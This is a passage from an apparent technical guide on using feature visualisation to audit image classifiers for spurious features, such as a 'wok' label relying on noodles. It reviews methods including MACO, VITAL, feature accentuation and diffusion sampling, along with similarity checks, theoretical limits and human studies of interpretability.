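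To find out how much came from the generator, the team trained three new classifiers, each on 1,000 ordinary classes and 1,000 altered ones. The altered photographs were cut into quarters and shuffled for one classifier, had their colours swapped for another, and were blurred for the third. With the same generator, the visualisations of the altered classes were jumbled, wrongly coloured or blurred, so the generator did not override what the classifiers had learned about layout, colour and sharpness. The experiment did not vary which objects appear together, which matters for the grass and noodles. To test that, an auditor could use the same generator with a classifier trained only on empty woks. Any noodles that still appeared would come from the generator.

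A generator can also make a target look less clear than it is. Image quality fell as the classifier's structure became less similar to that of the network the generator had learned from. A blurred visualisation might therefore result from a poor match between the two networks.

Recent generators are often diffusion models, which turn noise into an image by removing a little of the noise at a time. *DEXTER* (2025) optimises a text prompt for the diffusion model Stable Diffusion until the resulting picture activates the chosen units. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) object in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* that prompts can only steer the generator towards things that words can describe, while many features inside a network are hard to put into words. Zhao and Wang (2026) combine a diffusion model with a network that compresses images into codes in *Structured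 Visual Landscape*. They edit the codes directly, which avoids a separate optimisation for every image.

All of these methods involve a trade-off over how strongly to constrain the image. With weak constraints, the content comes from the classifier, but the image may be so strange that it has little to do with how the classifier processes photographs. Stronger constraints make the image look realistic, but some of its content may then come from the generator, which is a particular problem when the auditor is looking for spurious features.

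### How one image can mislead

Even a well-made image shows only one way of activating the target. *Feature Visualization* gives the example of a unit in a middle layer of InceptionV1. The ordinary visualisation contains eyes and edges that curve downwards, so a viewer might conclude that the unit detects the tops of dogs' heads. When the researchers generated several images that had to differ from one another, some had no eyes and one had edges that curved upwards. All the images shared the texture of fur. The dataset examples broadly confirmed this and included a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur.

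Repeating the optimisation from new random noise is often not enough to reveal this variety, because most runs end with similar images. Olah and colleagues instead optimised several images together and added a diversity term to the objective. For each image, they calculated how strongly every pair of channels in a layer was active in the same places:

Gᵢⱼ = Σ (activation of channel i × activation of channel j), summed over all positions

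This table of numbers, G, describes the textures in the image but not where they are. The diversity term compares the tables for each pair of images a and b:

C = −Σ cos(Gₐ, G_b), for all pairs with a ≠ b

The cosine is 1 if two tables have the same pattern and lower if they differ, so maximising C along with the activations makes the images less alike.

The diversity term can introduce features unrelated to the unit, and the researchers give eyes as an example. If noodles appear in one of eight diverse images for "wok", the auditor has a hypothesis to test, but the noodles might be there only because the other seven images lack them. The term also doesn't sort the images into natural groups. For a unit that responds to balls, it produced several types of ball but did not clearly separate footballs from golf balls or tennis balls.

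A label with varied training photographs can also produce an image without a clear object. Nguyen and colleagues often got patches of texture for such labels. Only about 2 per cent of the training photographs for "school bus" showed the bus in a standard view. When the team moved those photographs into a separate class and trained a new classifier, the visualisation for that class showed whole buses with wheels and windows. So a visualisation of "wok" that shows only metallic texture doesn't prove that the classifier ignores the shape of the pan.

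### MACO: fixing the strength of each wave

The Fourier method worked well on InceptionV1 but not on many later networks. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, made ten visualisations for each ImageNet label in a vision transformer and found far more fine detail than in real photographs. Their method, MACO, sets the strength of every wave to its average in ImageNet photographs and lets the computer adjust only the waves' positions, or phases. People recognise objects mainly from the phases, so the image can still show almost anything. If r is the list of fixed strengths and φ the list of phases, the method searches for

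φ* = argmax E[f(τ(F⁻¹(r · e^{iφ})))]

Here F⁻¹ turns the waves back into an image, τ is a random transformation, and E is the average over such transformations. The method has no λ to choose and keeps only two kinds of transformation, random crops and added noise. It also records which parts of the image had the largest gradients during the optimisation, and makes the other parts transparent.

Fel and colleagues visualised 500 labels in each of three networks. They measured how close the images were to real photographs of the same class, and how often six other classifiers recognised the intended label. For a ResNet, those classifiers recognised 82 to 97 per cent of the MACO images, compared with 20 to 64 per cent for the Fourier method. However, an image that revealed a quirk of one network could score badly on this test, because the other classifiers might not share that quirk. MACO images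 also helped people predict what activates a network, in a study with 174 participants.

The team then removed parts of the method one at a time and measured the effect on a vision transformer. In the table, a lower distance means that the images produce classifier activations more similar to those of real images.

| Method | Distance from real images | Logit |
|---|---|---|
| MACO with crops and noise | 208 | 5.1 |
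| MACO with noise only | 299 | 8.2 |
| MACO with neither | 325 | 11.7 |
| Fourier method with transformations | 259 | 3.2 |
| Fourier method without transformations | 313 | 12.4 |

For both methods, removing the transformations more than doubled the logit and made the images less realistic. Fel and colleagues also warn that an informative image of a spurious feature may need a mix of waves that natural images do not have, and MACO rules out such mixes. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) applies MACO to the summed activations of the neurons that contribute to a prediction.

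### Feature accentuation: starting from a real image

An auditor with a photograph of a frying pan that the classifier labels "wok" wants to know what in that photograph looks like a wok to the network. *Feature Accentuation* (2024) describes a method that starts from the photograph, x₀, and exaggerates whatever activates the target:

x* = argmax f(τ(x)) − λ‖h(τ(x)) − h(τ(x₀))‖

Here h gives the activations of a chosen layer, so the penalty grows as the new image's activations move further from the original's. Both images undergo the same random transformation. If λ is too low, the whole picture changes, and if it is too high, almost nothing does. Early layers work best for h. Comparing pixels directly produces faint patterns all over the image, and comparing late layers produces distortions.

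One classifier labelled a barber shop as a truck, and accentuating the truck logit turned the folds of a curtain into the side of a truck. But the method can also add features that were never there. When the researchers maximised the "school bus" logit on a photograph of an iguana, which strongly inhibits that logit, school-bus features appeared. A viewer could wrongly conclude that the network had seen something bus-like in the iguana. The researchers therefore combine the method with an attribution map, scaled against many other images, that hides regions with little effect on the target. Without this map, a viewer who sees strands appear in an accentuated frying pan can learn what could raise the "wok" score, but not what raised it in the original photograph.

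The researchers tested whether the network processes accentuated images in the same way as photographs, and whether these images help people predict which of two images activates a unit more. People chose correctly 58 per cent of the time with accentuated images, 56 per cent with dataset examples and 50 per cent with no explanation. The researchers acknowledge that keeping an accentuated image close to the original could make spurious features harder to find.

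### VITAL: matching the activations of photographs

*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) searches for an image that produces activations similar to those of about 50 reference photographs in several layers, instead of maximising the activation. The photographs are either examples of the label or whatever activates the unit most. The method compares how often each value occurs in a channel, regardless of position. Suppose a channel's activations at three positions are 5, 1 and 3 for the generated image, and the sorted values for the photographs are 1, 2 and 4. The method matches values by rank, so the targets are 4, 1 and 2. The error is ((5 − 4)² + (1 − 1)² + (3 − 2)²)/3, or about 0.67, and the method adjusts the image to reduce it. An image that repeats the same motif everywhere has too many high values, so its error is high.

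If most of the reference photographs show noodles, matching their activations will tend to put noodles in the image whether or not the classifier uses them, which could mislead an auditor. Görgün and colleagues recognised this problem for units inside the network, where the image for a unit that detects a bird's beak might also show grass. They therefore multiply each activation by an estimate of its contribution to the unit before matching. They do not do this by default for labels, because people find whole objects easier to understand. When they tried it on "agaric", a type of mushroom, the stem disappeared and the cap remained. An auditor who visualises the "wok" logit with VITAL should therefore turn this weighting on.

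The evaluation covered all the ImageNet labels in five networks, with three random seeds each. A ResNet-50 gave the intended label to 99.9 per cent of its VITAL images. CLIP, which was not used to make the images, recognised 67 per cent of them, compared with 69 per cent of real photographs. The 58 participants in a study also rated the VITAL images as clearer than those of other methods. These results establish that the class is recognisable in the images, but a picture of a wok with noodles would pass all the tests even if the classifier ignored the noodles.

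Another comparison tested whether the generated images activate their target units. For 90 units inside the ResNet-50, the researchers compared the activation on generated images with that on the 50 real images that activate each unit most. A score above 0.5 means that the generated images tend to activate the unit more. VITAL scored 0.56, the Fourier method 0.31 and MACO 0.26. The Fourier method and MACO are designed to maximise activation, but their images usually activated the units less than the real images did, so an auditor should always check the activation of the finished image.

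The same study raises doubts about how well MACO's results carry over to other settings. The ResNet-50 gave the intended label to only 29 per cent of its MACO images at 224 by 224 pixels, and to 2 per cent at 1,024 by 1,024, although the larger images looked clearer to the researchers. Fel and colleagues had reported that other classifiers recognised MACO images much better, but they used a different version of ResNet, image size and optimiser.

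### Sampling images in proportion to their activation

The newest of these methods, which Zhou and colleagues published in May 2026, produces a range of images in place of a single best one. They argue that the formula f(x) − λR(x) finds an extreme case, which may be quite unlike the images that normally activate the target. They instead look for a collection of images that activates the target to a chosen average level while remaining as similar as possible to natural images overall. If p(x) is the probability of image x among natural images, the solution is

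q(x) ∝ p(x) · e^{βf(x)}

A natural image is more likely to be sampled the more it activates the unit, and β sets the strength of this effect. Suppose one natural image in 100 contains noodles and activates a unit at 3, and the other 99 do not activate it. Then 1 per cent of the samples contain noodles at β = 0, about 17 per cent at β = 1, and about 80 per cent at β = 2.

In practice, a diffusion model stands in for p. At each denoising step, the computer predicts the finished image, calculates how to raise the target's activation and adjusts the picture in that direction. This process uses no text prompt. When Zhou and colleagues added a prompt as a second goal and gave it more and more weight, the content of the images changed completely, while the activation stayed between about 16 and 18. So an auditor who prompts the generator with "noodles" may get noodles that activate the unit, but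 learns little about what the unit normally responds to.

Even without a prompt, the diffusion model still influences the samples. If a unit responds only to the shape of a wok, the formula gives equal weight to woks with and without noodles, so noodles will appear in the samples as often as they do in the diffusion model's ordinary pictures of woks. They are evidence that the unit responds to noodles only if they appear more often than that, so the auditor needs a comparison set made without the nudges.

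Zhou and colleagues tested the method on 100 learned directions in DINOv3, a general-purpose image network, and adjusted the competing methods to reach similar activations. Four people and two AI models rated each set of four images from 1 to 4 on how clearly it conveyed a shared idea. The people gave the new method an average of 2.92, compared with 1.92 for MACO and 1.95 for a method that uses prompts. The raters' descriptions of the new method's images also agreed more closely, though raters can agree on an incorrect description. The test did not include a classifier's logits. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that relying on natural images may hide unnatural patterns that are important to how the network works. The method is also slower than ordinary optimisation and needs more memory.

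### Settings to fix and record

Since the settings affect what appears in the image, an auditor who keeps adjusting them until noodles appear has not found evidence that the network responds to noodles. The essay from Explainable Intelligent Systems compares this with a psychologist who tries several analyses until one gives a significant result. Researchers usually keep the changes that make images easier to understand, so clear images are weak evidence that the network is easy to understand. Nguyen and colleagues, for example, tried random combinations of λ, step size and number of steps and kept those that gave the best images. They found no correlation between how recognisable an image was and how strongly it activated its target, so the clearest image is not necessarily the most faithful.

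An auditor can avoid most of this problem by using labels that are not under investigation to adjust the settings, and finalising those settings before generating any image for "wok". The record should be complete enough for someone else to produce the same images.

| Setting | What to record |
|---|---|
| Objective | The exact network, the layer and unit or label, whether the target is a logit or a probability, and how a grid of activations becomes one number |
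| Constraints | Penalties and their weights, transformations and their ranges, and any generator or reference photographs, including where they came from |
| Optimisation | The starting image, image size, optimiser, step size and number of steps |
| Seeds | The numbers that determine the random noise and transformations |
| Number of images | How many for each target, and the weight of any diversity term |
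| Selection | Which images the report will show, and what would justify leaving one out |

The last two settings matter because the more images an auditor makes, the more likely it is that at least one will resemble the suspected feature by chance. If each image has a one-in-ten chance of containing something noodle-like by accident, a set of 20 has an 88 per cent chance of including at least one such image. The simplest rule is to show every image. If there are too many, the auditor can show those from the first few seeds on a list written in advance and state how many of the full set contain the suspected feature.

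## Checking whether the visualisations reflect how ordinary images are processed

Before interpreting the visualisations, the auditor needs to know whether the network processes them as it does photographs. A generated image can reach a high "wok" logit through units that hardly matter when the network processes a photograph of a wok. Anything the auditor learned from such an image would apply only to generated images. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann et al., 2024) proposes a check for this problem and proves limits on what a maximally activating image can reveal about any unit.

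### The similarity check

Photographs of the same class share features. Most photographs of cats show paws and whiskers, for example, so they tend to activate some of the same units. A good visualisation of "cat" should activate those units too, and the check measures how far it does so in each layer.

1. Collect photographs of several classes and discard any that the classifier labels wrongly.
2. Generate several visualisations of each class's logit.
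3. Run all the images through the network and record the activations in every layer.
4. In each layer, calculate the average correlation between photographs of the same class (S), between photographs of different classes (D), and between visualisations and photographs of the same class (V).
5. Scale the result for the visualisations:

scaled similarity = (V − D) / (S − D)

A score of 1 means that a visualisation is as similar to photographs of its class as those photographs are to each other, and 0 means that it is no more similar to them than photographs of other classes are. For example, if S is 0.30, D is 0.10 and V is 0.15, the scaled similarity is (0.15 − 0.10)/(0.30 − 0.10), or 0.25. The unscaled 0.15 would be hard to interpret, because even photographs of different classes have a similarity of 0.10.

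Geirhos and colleagues used Spearman's correlation, which compares the order of the activations and ignores their size. If a photograph activates four units at 1, 4, 2 and 3, and a visualisation activates them at 10, 90, 20 and 50, the order is the same and the correlation is 1. Two other measures of similarity led to the same conclusions.

Geirhos and colleagues chose logits because each logit corresponds to a known class of photographs. Units inside the network have no class known in advance. An auditor could instead use the photographs that activate a unit most, but they did not try this.

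InceptionV1 has 138 layers and sub-layers, the largest of which produces 802,816 values per image. Comparing all the photographs in ImageNet's validation set would have taken about 1,800 years, so the team picked ten classes at random, made ten visualisations of each, and calculated only a fraction of the correlations. They also left out the few layers where S and D differed by less than 0.01, because dividing by such a small difference would magnify noise. An auditor interested in one label needs far fewer comparisons.

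### The result for InceptionV1

The team tested visualisations made with the standard method from *Feature Visualization* on an InceptionV1 that nobody had altered to mislead an auditor. In roughly the first two thirds of the layers, the scaled similarity was close to 0. In many of these layers, a visualisation of "cat" was no more similar to cat photographs than photographs of flowers, aeroplanes or pizzas were. The scaled similarity rose in the last third.

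Low scores in the earliest layers alone would matter little, because a drawing of a cat can be good even if its textures are unusual. It is more serious that the low scores continue into layers that respond to parts of objects. The rise towards the end is also less reassuring than it looks, because the optimisation directly targets a logit, so the layers just before it have to produce something that favours the label. Geirhos and colleagues point out that similar activations in late layers can come from different processing in earlier ones.

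One possible explanation is that the network processes any unfamiliar image differently. To test this, the team recalculated the baselines with two other collections of photographs. ImageNet-V2 has the same classes as ImageNet, but standard classifiers are 10 to 15 per cent less accurate on it. NINCO contains only objects outside the ImageNet classes. In both collections, photographs of the same class were much more similar to each other than the visualisations were to ImageNet photographs, except in the last few layers. So this degree of unfamiliarity does not explain the result, although visualisations may be much more unfamiliar than anything in NINCO.

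The experiment covered one network, one visualisation method and ten classes, and Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that other networks might give different results. Two features of the measure could also lower the scores. First, it compares activations position by position (the 802,816 values in the largest layer are 64 channels at 112 by 112 positions), so a visualisation that repeats a motif across the picture may score low because it activates the right channels at different positions. Second, it weights every unit equally, although only some units matter for a given label. An auditor can test for both effects by averaging each channel over all positions before correlating, and by repeating the check with only the units that contribute most to "wok". There is more reason for concern if the scores stay near 0.

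### What a pass and a fail mean

According to Geirhos and colleagues, passing the check is necessary but not sufficient for a visualisation to be trustworthy. They give the example of a network trained on photographs in which all the cows stand on grass. Suppose a unit responds only to grass, and its visualisation shows a realistic cow on grass. The visualisation passes because the network processes it much like a photograph of a cow on grass, but a viewer might conclude that the unit detects cows.

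Similarly, if most training photographs of woks contain noodles, a realistic image of a wok full of noodles will pass whether the classifier relies on the pan, the noodles or both. Dataset examples always pass because they are photographs, even when they are as ambiguous as the dog with the tennis ball.

A fail is a warning, but Geirhos and colleagues draw a rather strong conclusion from it, that feature visualisation "does not explain how neural networks process natural images". The check measures overall similarity, while an auditor asks a narrower question, such as whether noodles raise the "wok" score. A visualisation that correctly isolated the cause of a high "wok" score would lack the stoves and kitchen tiles that many photographs of woks share, so it should score below 1 on the check. This does not explain a score near 0 in layers that respond to parts of objects, because even an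 isolated wok should have more in common with photographs of woks than a pizza does.

### The check and newer methods

Geirhos and colleagues recommend that anyone who proposes a new visualisation method run the check on it. *Feature Accentuation* did so, using a different correlation measure and averaging over all layers. Conventional visualisations again scored poorly. Accentuated images, which start from a photograph, were more similar to photographs of their class than those photographs were to each other. This is possible because an image that exaggerates what is typical of a class can be closer to each photograph than the photographs are to one another, just as the average of several numbers tends to be closer to each of them than they are to each other.

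However, the method makes a high score likely because it penalises moving away from the original photograph's activations. When the researchers removed the penalty, the similarity fell towards that of conventional visualisations. A very strong penalty gave excellent scores in early layers but worse ones in later layers, and a moderate penalty worked best overall. The researchers also found that an accentuated image can score well without staying especially close to the original photograph if it activates the network in ways that other photographs of the class do. An auditor who wants to know what makes a particular frying pan look like a wok could therefore be misled by an image that scores well because the method has added typical features of woks.

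Görgün and colleagues do not report the check for VITAL. Their closest test compares activations in only one layer, the last before the logits, for five breeds of dog. On a two-dimensional map of these activations, the VITAL images lay in the middle of the photographs of their breed, while images from the Fourier method all fell at a single point away from any photograph. VITAL would probably do well in other layers too, but mostly because it optimises images to match the activations of reference photographs.

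Another of their experiments illustrates how little such a match can reveal about the classifier. They added 20 photographs of other classes to the reference photographs for each label. This changed the resulting images enough that CLIP's recognition rate fell from 67 to 47 per cent, but the ResNet-50 under study still gave the intended label to 99.9 per cent of them.

In their main experiments on sampling images with a diffusion model, Zhou and colleagues measured activation, image quality and human ratings instead of similarity across layers. Their images scored 0.58 on one automatic measure of image quality, compared with 0.42 for MACO. A good-looking image can still activate the network in an unusual way, so measuring image quality does not replace checking similarity across layers.

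*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) evaluates MACO with a more closely related measure, a "plausibility score". This is the distance between a visualisation and real images of its class in the network's intermediate layers. The score can rank methods, but an auditor would still need the two baselines from the check to know whether the best method is good enough. The paper also warns that no single score is sufficient.

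### Why the peak of a function reveals little about the rest

The check tests particular images on a particular network. Geirhos and colleagues also asked, more generally, what a viewer could conclude from activation maximisation if it worked perfectly.

They treat a unit as a function f that takes an image and returns an activation. The viewer receives the images with the highest and lowest activations, along with both values. The viewer counts as understanding the unit only if they can predict f for other images, at least roughly.

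A function of a single number x between 0 and 1 is enough to show the difficulty. Suppose that the lowest activation is 0, at x = 0, and the highest is 1, at x = 1. Here are two functions that fit:

- The first stays at 0 until x = 0.5, then rises in a straight line to 1.
- The second rises in a straight line to 1 at x = 0.5, then stays there.

A very slight slope in the flat parts would make the lowest and highest points unique. At x = 0.5, the first function is 0 and the second is 1, so any prediction the viewer makes will be wrong by at least 0.5 for one of them. A viewer who always guesses the midpoint of the range does just as well.

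Geirhos and colleagues prove that the same problem arises for several broad classes of function. For every function in these classes and every method of prediction, there is a function in the same class with the same visualisation for which

|f(x) − prediction| ≥ (highest value − lowest value) / 2

for some input x. The viewer cannot even be sure whether f(x) is closer to the highest value or the lowest. The table summarises their results.

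| What the viewer knows about the function | Does the visualisation guarantee a useful prediction? |
|---|---|
| Nothing | No |
| It is a neural network, even a trained one | No |
| It consists of straight or flat pieces | No |
| It always rises, or always falls, as the inputs increase | No |
| It is convex, meaning that it never curves downwards | No, the error can still be a quarter of the range |
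| It cannot change faster than a known rate | Only a rough one, and only if the rate is low |
| It is linear, with several inputs | Not in every case |
| It is linear, with one input | Yes, an exact one |
| It is constant | Yes, an exact one |

The limit on the rate of change helps because it rules out sudden jumps. Both functions in the example rise at a rate of 2. If the viewer knew that the rate never exceeded 1, the function would have to be a straight line from 0 to 1, and the viewer could predict every value. Adversarial examples show that ordinary image classifiers are far from meeting such a condition.

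Adding more images of the same kind does not restore the guarantee, because two functions can share their five or ten highest points and still differ greatly near them. Geirhos and colleagues therefore expect the same limits to apply to dataset examples, even though these pass the similarity check.

### Two units with the same visualisation

The problem also arises with woks and noodles. Let a be the degree to which an image contains the shape of a wok, and b the degree to which it contains noodles, both from 0 to 1. Suppose that a network has two units:

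unit 1 = 0.9a + 0.1b

unit 2 = 0.1a + 0.9b

| Image | a | b | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither wok nor noodles | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wok without noodles | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Noodles without wok | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Wok with noodles | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Both units are most active when the wok and the noodles are fully present, and least active when both are absent, so their visualisations are identical and show a wok full of noodles. But unit 1 mainly detects woks and unit 2 mainly detects noodles. On an empty wok, unit 1 gives 0.9 and unit 2 gives 0.1. If the "wok" logit depends on unit 2, the classifier may well mislabel a frying pan full of noodles as a wok, whereas if it depends on unit 1, the noodles will make little difference.

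Both functions are linear, about as simple as a function of two inputs can be. From the highest and lowest points, a viewer can tell only that neither weight is negative and that the two weights add up to 1. Geirhos and colleagues' proof for linear functions of two inputs wrongly includes this case among those where the viewer can recover the function exactly, so the limitation is slightly broader than their proof suggests.

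Regularisation could help the viewer tell the units apart, as they point out for linear functions in general. If the optimisation subtracts a penalty of 0.5(a² + b²) from the activation, the best image for unit 1 has a = 0.9 and b = 0.1, which is a clear wok with a trace of noodles. The values are reversed for unit 2. But in practice, regularisers penalise pixel values or fine detail, not the amount of wok or noodles, so an auditor can't assume that features will appear in an image in proportion to their weights.

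Sampling a range of images, as Zhou and colleagues do, can also distinguish the units. In their formula, an image's probability grows with e^{βf(x)}. If the four kinds of image in the table are equally common and β is 5, about 62 per cent of the samples for each unit show a wok with noodles, but 37 per cent of the samples for unit 1 show an empty wok, compared with less than 1 per cent for unit 2. This works less well if the diffusion model rarely produces empty woks, because few will then appear in either set.

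This kind of sampling does not search for a single best image. Geirhos and colleagues see a radical departure from activation maximisation as one of two ways forward. The other is to make much stronger assumptions about the network, for example by designing it so that its units are closer to linear. An auditor can check the two units in the example much more easily by running a photograph of an empty wok through the network and looking at the activations.

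### How far the theorems apply to trained networks

The theorems show that visualisations cannot guarantee that a viewer understands a unit correctly. For any unit the viewer does understand correctly, there is another function with the same visualisation that the viewer would get wrong. But training may seldom produce that function, so the theorems do not show that visualisations usually mislead people about the units of real classifiers.

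The result for trained networks is also weaker than it sounds. Geirhos and colleagues prove it by choosing training data in which every possible input is equally likely, which for images would mean training almost entirely on noise. The proof shows that some training data would lead to a misleading unit, but not that ImageNet would. The theorems also concern the error on the worst input, which might be an image that no camera would ever produce.

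Geirhos and colleagues reply that their counterexamples are very simple functions, of a kind that ordinary training could easily produce. They leave open how often this happens. Answering that would require a much better understanding of what networks learn from realistic data.

Some evidence suggests that real units are easier to understand than the worst case. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020), Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues showed people visualisations of a unit and asked which of two photographs activated it strongly. People did better than chance, although example photographs helped them more. If misleading units were as common in the network as helpful ones, errors would have cancelled out successes and people would have scored at chance. Geirhos and colleagues argue that the above-chance scores are consistent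 with the theorems, because a viewer who is right about one function must be wrong about another. That is true across all possible functions, but a trained network contains only some of them.

The task was also easier than an audit, because one photograph in each pair activated the unit extremely strongly and the other extremely weakly. An auditor often needs to know about cases in between, such as a frying pan with a few noodles in it, and these are harder to predict from the extremes.

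The theory suggests that simpler units should be easier to understand, and Geirhos and colleagues tested this on 84 units of InceptionV1. For each unit, they started from 20 photographs that activated it strongly, optimised them to activate it more, and measured how sharply the direction of change turned between steps. People had found units easier to interpret when the direction turned less in the first few steps (a correlation of −0.36). The relationship weakened when the team included all 512 steps, and a second measure of how straight the path was showed no relationship (0.02). They call the evidence very preliminary, and it is too weak to help an auditor decide which units to trust.

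### Exploration and confirmation

Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualisations to find ideas to test (exploratory use), but not as evidence that those ideas are correct (confirmatory use). They still consider visualisations useful for studying what a network has learned, and advise combining them with other methods, including dataset examples.

In the wok audit, noodles in a visualisation are a good reason to test whether the classifier relies on them, but not enough to conclude that it does. Their absence from a visualisation does not rule out that reliance either.

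Agreement between the visualisation and the dataset examples can also mislead an auditor, because both show only what activates the unit most. Both would show woks full of noodles for unit 1 and for unit 2. Photographs of empty woks and of noodles in other dishes are more informative, because the two units respond to them differently.

The auditor can use the similarity check in the same exploratory way, to decide how much effort to put into reading a set of visualisations. If the scores are near 0 in the layers that respond to parts of objects, it makes sense to look for ideas in dataset examples first. The scores for each layer belong in the auditor's record of settings.

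## Reading the visualisations: how well people identify the feature

Once the auditor has visualisations of the "wok" logit and the units behind it, someone has to describe what they show. Nobody knows for certain what a unit in a trained network responds to, so researchers can't simply mark these descriptions right or wrong. Most experiments instead ask people to predict which of two pictures activates a unit more.

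### Choosing between two photographs

Borowski and colleagues showed people nine images that activate a channel of InceptionV1 strongly and nine that activate it very weakly, then asked which of two new photographs activates the channel strongly. In the first experiment, ten people who knew convolutional networks worked through 45 channels. They chose correctly 82 per cent of the time when the reference images were visualisations, 92 per cent when they were photographs, and about half the time without reference images. When they chose correctly, they were 3.7 seconds faster with photographs than with visualisations.

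In a second experiment with 23 people, the 13 with no experience of such networks did about as well as the experts, so an auditor can recruit readers from outside the field. When the reference was a single strongly activating image, people scored 64 per cent with a visualisation and 73 per cent with a photograph. When it was nine images, they scored 72 per cent with visualisations and 91 per cent with photographs. People in the first experiment scored 82 per cent with visualisations under the same conditions, so the exact figure depends on the channels and the participants.

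Some participants said they had worked by elimination. If they recognised one photograph as the weakly activating kind, they chose the other. To measure how well this strategy works, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, kept the weakly activating references but replaced the strongly activating ones with photographs from the middle of the ranking, which reveal almost nothing about the unit. People still chose correctly 60.0 per cent of the time for a ResNet-50 and 53.6 per cent for a vision transformer. A score above 50 per cent therefore doesn't prove that people understood what the unit responds to. Someone may pick the right photograph because they can tell that a unit doesn't detect sweetcorn, without being able to say that it detects noodles.

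### Predicting the effect of covering part of a photograph

If a visualisation isolates the cause of an activation, as Olah and colleagues argue, a viewer should be able to predict the effect of removing that cause. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues tested this in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021), using photographs that strongly activated a channel of InceptionV1. They made two copies of each photograph and covered a square patch in each, placed where it lowered the activation most in one copy and least in the other. Participants were asked to choose the copy that activated the channel more.

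The researchers assigned 50 crowdworkers to each kind of reference image. Two of the researchers also did the task to estimate how well a person could do.

| Reference images | Crowdworkers, % correct | Two researchers, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| Visualisations | 67 | 69 |
| Photographs | 67 | 73 |
| Both | 67 | 68 |
| Photographs blurred except for the most important patch | 66 | 70 |
| None | 60 | 62 |

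Visualisations helped, but no more than photographs did, and showing both together did not help further. A person who always chose the copy with less of the main object covered would have scored 63 per cent without knowing anything about the channel. This is discouraging for an auditor, because covering part of a picture resembles removing the noodles from a photograph of a wok. However, the square had a fixed size, so it may not have covered the important feature exactly. Accuracy tended to be higher when the two patches had very different effects.

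*Sparks of Explainability* describes a repeat of this task with MACO images and three networks. The targets were units of the output layer, so participants predicted a label's score. The comparison group saw no visualisations, and no group saw only dataset examples. So although MACO images helped participants, the study doesn't show that they are better than photographs.

### Larger and newer networks

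*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested whether networks newer than InceptionV1 are easier to interpret. It repeated the task of choosing between two photographs for nine networks with 6.8 million to 89 million parameters. Some had been trained on about a million images and others on 400 million. At least 63 crowdworkers took part for each network, and 30 people judged each unit.

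With photographs as references, people were right about 80 per cent of the time for every network, and no newer network was easier to interpret than InceptionV1. Visualisations helped less than photographs for every network that the researchers tested with both. A ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples had more helpful visualisations than an ordinary one, but they still helped less than photographs. The researchers left out visualisations of vision transformers because they knew of no generally accepted way to make them.

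The researchers then made the task harder for two of the networks by replacing the most extreme photographs with ones near the 1st and 99th percentiles of activation. This is a small change, since a photograph at the 99th percentile still activates a unit more than nearly all other photographs do, but accuracy with visualisations fell almost to chance.

Colin and colleagues published the newest of these studies in May 2026. They tested directions from sparse autoencoders, instead of single units, in six vision transformers. Two of the transformers were trained on labelled images, and the other four were general-purpose networks such as CLIP and DINOv3. For each direction, participants saw a MACO visualisation, nine photographs that activated it strongly, and heatmaps of where it was active. Some participants then clicked on the part of a new photograph where they expected the direction to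 be active, and others described the direction in a sentence. Neither task offers two options to choose from, so participants couldn't answer by elimination.

The median score for clicking was 0.86 for the larger network trained on labelled images and between 0.71 and 0.80 for the four general-purpose networks, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Directions that respond to a small area of the picture were easier to read than those that respond to large areas, which suggests that readers will identify a bowl of noodles more easily than a watery background. The correlation across networks was 0.91, but there were only six networks.

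Participants saw all three kinds of picture together, so the study can't show how much the visualisation contributed. The closest recent comparison is in *Feature Accentuation*, where accentuated images and dataset examples were about equally helpful.

### When generated images are still worth using

People predict a unit's behaviour better with visualisations than with no reference images. But for predicting how a network responds to ordinary photographs, other photographs are at least as good and often better. Borowski and colleagues also found that visualisations activated the channels about ten times as strongly as the most activating photographs. When they stopped the optimisation early to match the photographs' activations, the images showed hardly any meaningful features.

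Asking viewers to choose between two photographs favours dataset examples over visualisations in one respect. If a unit responds to feathers, in an example from Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, its dataset examples will probably show birds. A viewer who wrongly concluded that the unit responds to birds would still usually pick the right photograph, because the new photographs come from the same collection. An auditor needs to tell feathers from birds, just as they need to tell noodles from woks. Covering part of a photograph tests this more directly, and visualisations did only as well as dataset examples on that task.

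The best argument for generated images is that they can show features missing from the auditor's data. Suppose a company trained a classifier on its own catalogue, in which every wok had a yellow price sticker. An auditor who has only ImageNet may find no dataset example with such a sticker. The optimisation needs only the network, so the sticker could still appear in the generated image for "wok". None of the experiments above tested this situation, because they all took their photographs from ImageNet, but studies with planted faults come closer to it.

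### Common reading errors

Many participants seem to have relied on what stood out in the photograph instead of what the visualisation showed. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues measured agreement between participants' answers with Cohen's kappa, on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. People who had seen visualisations scored only 0.14 with one another, but 0.27 with a computer model that predicts where people look in a photograph. People who had seen no reference images scored 0.28 with one another. Some of the agreement with the model arises because the conspicuous region was often the right answer; the model alone would have answered 61 per cent correctly.

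A reader who knows the suspected answer may see it in an ambiguous image. None of these studies tested this by telling only some readers the answer. In one part of Görgün and colleagues' study of VITAL, participants saw a word and rated how well an image reflected it. The researchers noted that the word gives away the answer, so they also asked people to describe an image without any hint. Descriptions of VITAL images were closer to the class name than descriptions of other methods' images. Closeness to the class name is the wrong standard for an audit, because a reader who writes "wok" would score better than one who notices the noodles.

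A reader looking at a polysemantic unit may name one feature and miss the others. These experiments don't measure how often this happens, because most participants chose between pictures rather than naming features, and Colin and colleagues chose sparse autoencoders to avoid units with several meanings. Borowski and colleagues noticed that people had trouble with channels whose reference images varied widely, and with channels where the decisive feature seemed to be a small detail, such as an eye.

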